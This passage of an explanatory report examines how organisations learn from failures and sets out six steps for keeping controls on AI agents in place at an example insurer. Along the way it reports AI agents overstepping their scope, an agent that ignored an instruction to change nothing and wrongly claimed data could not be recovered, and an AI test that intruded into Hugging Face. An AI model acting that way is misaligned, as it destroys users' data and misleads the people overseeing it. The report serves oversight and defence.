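| What a poor performer faced | A low ranking in front of other chief executives, and possible trouble with insurance | No explicit penalty |
| How much members could see | Each plant's rank | Little about one another's practices |
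| What one member's failure could cost the rest | Part of the bill, and perhaps the industry's future | Damage to the industry's reputation |

The difference in sanctions probably explains much of the difference in results, but the industries also differed in other ways that could have affected them. Nuclear operators were a small group doing nearly the same job under a powerful federal regulator. Chemical companies make thousands of products by different methods, so ranking their plants would have been much harder. The studies also used different methods, since King and Lenox had a comparison group and Rees wrote an account of one industry.

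Chemical makers did eventually add outside checks. When Lenox repeated the criticism in 2002, the industry replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. Lenox acknowledged that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, but mainly credited public pressure and more efficient production. Companies in a weak program can therefore improve for reasons unrelated to the program.

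### Why the BP oil spill might not bring lasting change

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. Few industrial accidents have been so visible for so long. Even so, Andrew Hoffman and P. Devereaux Jennings doubted that it would transform the industry or the country's relationship with oil, in a 2011 article called *The BP Oil Spill as a Cultural Anomaly?*

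On this view, a disaster brings lasting change when people can't fit it into what they already believe. The BP oil spill was horrifying but fairly easy to reconcile with existing beliefs. Someone who thought offshore drilling was basically safe could blame BP for being careless, and someone who thought oil companies were reckless could see it as another example. Neither had to reconsider nearly everyone's dependence on oil.

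The US government did stop deepwater drilling for several months. In 2016 it introduced stricter rules for wells, then relaxed some of them in 2019. That looks a little like the drug makers' cycle, although a change of government was also a major reason for relaxing the rules.

Companies can likewise dismiss the Hugging Face intrusion by blaming OpenAI for a careless test. The Medicare breach is harder to dismiss because the agent was doing ordinary research.

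### What companies did after data breaches

Data breaches are the closest comparison because they happen in every industry and the remedies, such as narrower access and better logs, are often the same ones that limit agents.

Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues studied successful cyberattacks on public companies in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (2021). When attackers took customers' financial information, the company's market value fell by much more than the attack's direct costs. Boards of the attacked companies then gave more attention to risk management, and the companies cut their chief executives' bonuses.

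A pay cut is more convincing than a speech because someone loses money. But neither the pay cut nor the board's attention shows whether the company removed anyone's access to its databases. The attacks that led to these changes also took customers' personal financial data. No AI agent failure in 2025 or 2026 is known to have caused a loss of such data on that scale, so we should expect a weaker response.

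In *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance* (2022), Musaib Ashraf found that companies improved their internal controls after breaches at peer companies. Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's records and financial reports reliable, so improving them doesn't necessarily make the company harder to hack. Still, the finding suggests that companies can learn from disasters at other companies.

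Companies also know much more about one another's data breaches than about one another's agent failures. In the United States, state laws generally require a company to tell people when it has exposed their personal data. If the insurer's agent overwrites 500 claims and nobody outside the company sees them, the insurer may not have to tell anyone except the customers whose payments were wrong. Other insurers would then be unable to learn from the failure.

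### Which conditions the agent failures met

Five conditions come up repeatedly in this research: a severe failure, a company similar enough to learn from it, a cause that investigators can identify, a published investigation, and someone outside the company who can insist on change. No study tests all five together, so there is no basis for combining them into a score that predicts what a company will do. But they help explain why the same headlines could have a large effect on an AI laboratory and almost none on an insurer.

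| Condition | AI laboratories | The insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Modest known damage, but an alarming intrusion | No loss of its own |
| Similarity | High, since several ran the same kind of test | Low for Hugging Face, higher for Replit and Medicare |
| Identifiable cause | Yes for the hacking tests: faulty isolation and alerts that staff did not act on | Yes, if somebody translates the cause into its own systems |
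| Published investigation | Several detailed reports on Hugging Face, little on Meta | The same reports, written mostly for security specialists |
| Outside pressure to change | Strong, from governments and from other companies | Little that was specific to its agents |

Severity is the least straightforward of the five. A severe failure gets a company's attention but doesn't ensure that it finds the right remedy. NASA investigated Columbia far more thoroughly than Atlantis, and the drug makers changed after serious errors. But in Haunschild and Sullivan's data, airlines whose past events had been more severe went on to have more events on average. Some of those airlines may have been more dangerous to begin with.

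The company's industry may matter less in judging similarity than it did for banks, since a retailer's agents can have much the same permissions as the insurer's. The insurer's managers read the insurance press, so they could easily miss a relevant failure at the retailer.

The published reports on the Hugging Face intrusion are better than what most companies get after a competitor's failure. But railroads learned from agencies that routinely investigated accidents and addressed their recommendations to the whole industry. An insurer that uses AI agents to process claims gets no such recommendation, so it has to find the report, work out what it means for claims processing, and persuade its own colleagues.

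Outside pressure was the condition that ordinary companies most clearly lacked. An insurer, for example, could agree with every report and change nothing, and nobody would rank it last in front of its competitors. Responsible Care is therefore a better guide than INPO to what most companies will do on their own.

### Lessons that a new model can make obsolete

An airline that improves its de-icing procedure can use it for decades, because ice will keep affecting wings in the same way. Haunschild and Sullivan gave an accident from three years earlier a third as much weight as one from the previous year, which is reasonable for an industry that keeps its planes for so long. A company's AI vendor can replace the model behind its agents several times in three years, so the lessons of an agent failure may become outdated sooner.

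The age of an incident therefore matters much more for some of its lessons than for others. Here is how the insurer might sort those from the Replit deletion:

| Lesson | After the vendor changes the model |
|---|---|
| Keep test databases separate from live ones | Still applies |
| Practice restoring data from backups | Still applies |
| An agent may ignore an instruction to change nothing | Test the new model, and don't rely on the instruction meanwhile |
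| An agent may wrongly say that data can't be recovered | Test the new model, and check the backups whatever it says |

The first two lessons are about the insurer's own systems and will last as long as those systems do. The other two are about how a model behaves. If the insurer responded to the incident only by adding a firmly worded instruction, it could lose most of the benefit when the model was upgraded, even if everyone remembered the lessons.

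Frequent changes to AI agents also make their error rates harder to compare over time. A US airline in the 1980s and 1990s could compare this year's accident rate with last year's and reasonably assume that its operations were similar in both years. If the insurer's agents make half as many errors after an incident, the improvement may come from its new controls or from a better model introduced the same month. To find out, the insurer could run the old and new models on the same sample of past claims, with the controls off, in a copy of its systems.

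The insurer can test each new model under the conditions of the Replit deletion before giving it access to live records. Older industries lack this advantage, since an airline can't repeat a real crash to see whether a new pilot would do better.

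## Making a response last after the news coverage ends

A company can take an incident seriously while it is in the news but lose interest before changing any agent's access. The six steps below put the most important changes early and make it easier to notice if someone undoes them. Nobody has tested the steps as a set, but some evidence supports most of them. Several also appear in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other government agencies.

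### Step 1: Write down what would trigger a change

Before the next incident, the company lists the facts that would make it change an agent's access and what it would change. Otherwise, managers have to decide while the headlines are frightening or after public attention has faded.

It also has to choose which changes happen automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. That works for a company's own incidents, because its logs can supply the facts within seconds. After a publicized failure, somebody first has to apply the relevance test. The insurer's list might look like this:

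| Fact | Change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's agent destroys data using a permission that the insurer's agents also have | Remove the permission from every agent that doesn't need it | Five working days |
| One of the insurer's agents changes the wrong customer's record twice in a month | That agent loses write access until someone fixes the cause | Same day |
| The vendor replaces the model | The agents work on a copy of the records until they pass the insurer's tests | Before the switch |
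| An incident fails the relevance test | None, but the owner records why | Five working days |

Companies need the vendor's cooperation for the third row, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice of model changes. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) reports similar advice from technology executives. In *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026), Navrina Singh of the AI governance company Credo AI says companies can't assume an agent will behave as intended just because it "passed an initial safety test."

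This step usually fails when the listed change is only a discussion. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each.

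The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. The share of the agent's overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided case by case. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133. The participants were members of the public handling simulated errands, and managers might do better. But "the committee will review the agent's access" is also an "ask" rule, and a company that adopts it is in about the same position as it would be without a list.

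### Step 2: Name an owner who can cut permissions

One person, with a deputy, should be able to remove any agent's access without the consent of the department that uses the agent. The company can give that power to a central team or leave it with the teams that run the agents.

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, chose a central team that must approve any agent its employees build. In August 2026 it introduced an in-house agent platform called MyAgent and gave about 90,000 employees access. Kell reports that the team had authorized around 700 agents by mid-September. Thimaya Subaiya, an executive vice president, said Cisco would not authorize any agents sold by outside vendors.

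This gives Cisco one place to shut an agent off, but the 700 approvals don't show how strict the team is without the number of proposals it rejected. Subaiya said the goal was to stop the uncontrolled spread of agents across the company, and a platform of that size probably took longer to build than the few weeks since the July disclosures. Cisco's platform is therefore a good example of a control, but weak evidence that a publicized failure caused one.

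Workday, a business software company, combines the two approaches. It keeps a register of its agents and other non-human accounts, using an "agent system of record" that it also sells to customers. Its chief technology officer, Gabe Monroy, told Kell that the teams running the agents must also be responsible for them. An owner can't cut off an agent that nobody has listed, though listing an agent doesn't limit what it can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running, and denying access to any that aren't on it.

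The owner often has the title but no power over the agents. The insurer can test this with a drill in which the owner switches off one claims agent for an hour on a normal workday, then records how long it took to switch off and who objected. If the head of claims can get the agent switched back on with a phone call, the head of claims has the power the owner is supposed to have.

### Step 3: Reduce access before writing a policy

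A new policy takes months to draft, and the agents keep their old access in the meantime. Once the policy is finished, managers may feel that they have responded. Even if the policy is only symbolic, it can survive for years. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from the daily work.

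Some promises do lead to changes. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn when a commitment to self-regulate improved compliance. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement. The insurer may most need to check the promises of the department whose agents have caused the most trouble.

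Removing a permission works on the day someone does it, even if nobody reads the memo. The insurer's owner starts with a year of logs for the 12 agents that can change live records:

| Agents | What they do with write access | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four that draft letters and summarize claims | Nothing | Remove it |
| Three that update contact details | Make many small changes, none urgent | Remove it. The agents propose changes, and ordinary software applies those that match the customer's form and sends the rest to a person |
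| Three that update claim notes | Make frequent changes that staff can reverse | Keep it, but remove permission to delete |
| Two that change payments and policy terms | Make changes that can cost money | Keep it, but have a person approve payments over $1,000 and any change to a customer's cover |

Seven of the 12 agents lose write access. Four of them weren't using it, so the insurer gives up nothing.

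Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported in September that other companies were making similar choices, limiting what agents could do and which systems they could reach, and setting when people had to step in. It cited a study of 500 large organizations by the technology services company Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

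Some of the caution may have nothing to do with the summer's news. The article attributes the restrictions to fear of rogue agents, but the study came out "earlier this year" and blamed weak governance, data access and accountability as well as security. Some companies may also use agents for simple tasks because the agents aren't good enough at harder ones. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI told Business Standard that the discussion had turned to using several specialized agents instead of one with full access. The insurer could do this by having one of its two payment agents prepare payments and the other send them.

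When access cuts fail, it is usually because a task stops working and an administrator restores the old permission the same day. Staff need a quick way to ask for access back, and Step 5 limits how long they can keep it.

### What human approval costs

The cost depends mostly on how many actions need human review. This example assumes that each of the insurer's agents completes 15,000 runs a year. The review times below are also assumptions, which the insurer should replace after timing a few dozen of its own reviews.

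| Check | Reviews a year | Minutes each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact changes that don't match the form (5% of 45,000 runs) | 2,250 | 2 | 75 |
| Larger payments and changes to cover (10% of 30,000 runs) | 3,000 | 5 | 250 |
| A random sample of claim notes (2% of 45,000 runs) | 900 | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 6,150 | | 355 |

At $50 an hour, the checks cost $17,750 a year. With a 2% annual chance of a $3 million loss, they would pay for themselves if they prevented about 30% of the expected loss. If payment reviews take ten minutes, the total in the table rises to 605 hours, still about a fifth of the 3,000 hours needed for a one-minute look at every run.

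### When approvals become automatic

Shorter queues also make reviewers more likely to catch a problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test, which used the company's coding agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

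Anthropic was making the case for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also in a test environment, so they had less to lose than an employee approving a real payment. And the people who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is low enough that the insurer shouldn't count on approvals until it has tested its own reviewers.

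Practitioners describe the same habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered those questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges. This supports requiring approval only for serious actions, as the insurer's plan does. Its reviewers would see about 25 items each working day, rather than the 720 they would see if they had to approve every run.

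Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't show what the command would do to the files. A claims reviewer, for example, should see "pay $8,400 to a bank account added yesterday" instead of a line of code.

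*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill needed to do it well. It recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and deliberately slowing them down at important moments. The insurer could have two people alternate weeks in the job and make them type each payment amount before approving it. The paper is an argument based on earlier research, so the insurer should plant errors in the queue to check whether these measures work.

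An automated check could screen everything and leave the hardest cases to people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its 89% figure comes from coding commands, and nobody knows how well such a check would spot a fraudulent repair estimate.

### Step 4: Record out-of-scope actions that did no harm

The insurer can learn about its agents from mistakes that do no harm, but people forget those mistakes quickly. Last year, the insurer's controls stopped 60 out-of-scope actions. Writing them up at 15 minutes each would take 15 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prioritizing cases where a safeguard stopped an agent or a reviewer refused its request.

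Logs can record the agent, the model version, the attempted action and the control that stopped it. They will miss the correction when a claims handler fixes an address without telling anyone, so the insurer also needs a form that takes a minute to fill in.

After a failure, a company has to decide what lesson to write down. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, observe that organizations often respond by adding another prohibition. They propose instead recording what distinguished the failure from cases where the same action worked. Suppose an agent overwrites the address of one Maria Lopez with another's. The rule "Don't overwrite addresses" would stop the agent from doing its job, so the company could instead write "Check the policy number when two customers share a name," which gives the agent a specific check to make. The method has not been tested in a trial, but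 it would take little effort to try.

Li and Zhao also warn that a permanent record of who failed can discourage people from being honest. The insurer can record the agent's name and leave out staff names. It should also avoid rewarding departments for low counts, because the easiest way to lower a count is to stop reporting.

### Step 5: Put an end date on every exception

Exceptions accumulate because people grant them to solve an immediate problem and have no such reason to remove them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking permission. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

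On the end date, the company can either send a reminder and leave the access in place, or let the access expire unless someone renews it. Expiry is much safer, because the access ends if everyone forgets about it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expiry timers when agents pass permissions to one another, and temporary credentials that stop working when the job is done.

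Suppose a storm brings the insurer 4,000 claims in a week, and the head of claims wants one of the agents that handle contact details to go back to changing live records directly. The owner grants write access for 14 days. The head of claims can renew it once by giving a reason, but a second renewal goes to the risk committee. Without that limit, renewal becomes as routine as the approvals. Repeated renewals for the same reason are one of the signs of drift.

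### Restrictions can outlive their purpose too

A frightened company may overreact. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that organizations under threat tend to take in less information, concentrate control at the top and fall back on familiar responses. This can work against a familiar threat, but if the threat is new, the response may be wrong and the organization has made itself less able to notice the mistake.

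After a bad week of headlines, the insurer's directors might ban all 40 agents, even though 28 of them can't change a live record and those 28 do 70% of the work. Staff with a backlog might then start pasting customers' details into personal chatbot accounts, which the insurer can't log. After two months the ban might become unbearable, and the directors would lift it for all 40 agents, including the four that never needed write access.

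A temporary halt is still sensible when nobody knows what an agent is doing. The insurer should limit the halt to a fixed period, such as ten working days, and list the facts it needs by then. Cisco's refusal to allow vendors' agents is also a broad restriction, but employees have an approved alternative, so they have less reason to work around the restriction.

### Step 6: Have an outsider check after 90 days

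Someone outside the team that runs the agents should check after 90 days whether the changes are still in place. No research singles out 90 days, but it is long enough for the headlines to fade and a quarterly deadline to pass, and short enough that people remember what they agreed to.

The checker could be an internal auditor or an outside firm. An internal auditor already knows the insurer's systems and costs less, but an outside firm can more easily give the head of claims bad news. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with powerful access. For 12 agents, an internal auditor who reports to the board would probably be enough.

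This check tends to fail when the auditor reads the policy, interviews the owner and never opens the logs. The insurer's auditor should ask for these records:

| Record | What it should show if the change held |
|---|---|
| The database's own log of changes | No changes to live records from the seven agents' accounts, except during a recorded exception |
| Exports of permissions from day 1 and day 90 | Five agents with write access, and no delete permission for the three that update claim notes |
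| The list of exceptions | None past its end date |
| The approval log | Reviewers rejected most of the planted errors |
| The record of harmless out-of-scope actions | Roughly 15 entries, at last year's rate |

The database log is the best single record. Each export describes only one day, so an administrator could restore an agent's access on day 2 and remove it on day 89 without either export showing the change. The database log covers the whole period, provided that neither the agents nor the team running them can edit it. The auditor should also be suspicious if the last record is empty, because it is more likely that people stopped writing things down than that the agents behaved perfectly for three months.

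### What other organizations can demand

Companies are more likely to keep a control if they would lose something by dropping it. By late 2026, companies that used AI agents faced pressure from their insurers, government agencies and customers, but these groups did little to reward specific controls.

Insurers once covered many AI losses because their policies didn't mention AI. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the broadest exclusion removes general liability cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, and expects disputes about what that phrase includes. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers ask state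 regulators for permission to use the exclusions. An insurer that gets permission may still leave them out of a particular policy.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber insurers were clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. But a cyber policy usually requires a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent can cause a loss using access that the company gave it. If a claims agent at the insurer with 12 agents emails 5,000 medical files to the wrong address, the company may have to argue with its cyber insurer over whether anything "unauthorized" happened.

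That insurer buys liability cover like any other company, so it should ask its broker in writing how each policy would treat a few specific events. If an AI agent sent a letter defaming a customer, the claim might fall under general liability, where the new exclusions apply. A wrong payment would more likely fall under professional liability. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading in both kinds of policy and that most clients haven't checked for them. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports a similar warning from Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk.

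A company that doesn't know it has lost insurance cover has no reason to become more careful. Exclusions also apply equally to a company that removed write access from seven agents and one that removed nothing. Insurers would do more to keep controls in place if they asked for exports of agents' permissions at renewal and charged less for tighter access.

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the allied agencies' guidance. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May, more than two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so it wasn't a response to the summer's disclosures. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and changing insurance claims hardly fits that description. The insurer may have good reasons to go further, but it should write them down. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies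 to build "defensible records of risk mitigation" because they should expect stricter compliance demands. After a serious loss, a customer's lawyer could well ask why the insurer ignored published advice.

Customers can make more specific demands. An employer that buys group insurance could require its insurer to get human approval for any change to employees' benefits, ask for the approval log every quarter, and switch insurers if the log doesn't arrive. Business partners can also refuse to deal with agents. Mills (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks*, reports that JP Morgan Chase and Charles Schwab began blocking unauthorized third-party agents from customers' accounts in October, citing regulatory and liability concerns.

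An insurer that uses a vendor's model is probably still responsible for its own decisions. Joe Atkinson of the consulting firm PwC told Kell that "the agent made me do it" would not be a defense. If an agent wrongly refuses a claim, the customer's contract is still with the insurer. The insurer's contract with the vendor determines whether it can recover the money and may cap what the vendor owes, so someone should check those terms before the agent is allowed to make payments.

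Many of the AI safety rules in the news don't apply to the insurer. Some US state laws, for example, require companies that develop the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't require this of an insurer that only uses such a model. The European Union's AI Act covers both groups. It sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and its human oversight requirements for high-risk uses also affect the companies using those systems. A manager who hears that "AI is regulated now" should ask which companies the rule covers. Even a rule that covers only developers can help the insurer, because developers' incident reports may contain the facts it needs for its list of triggers.
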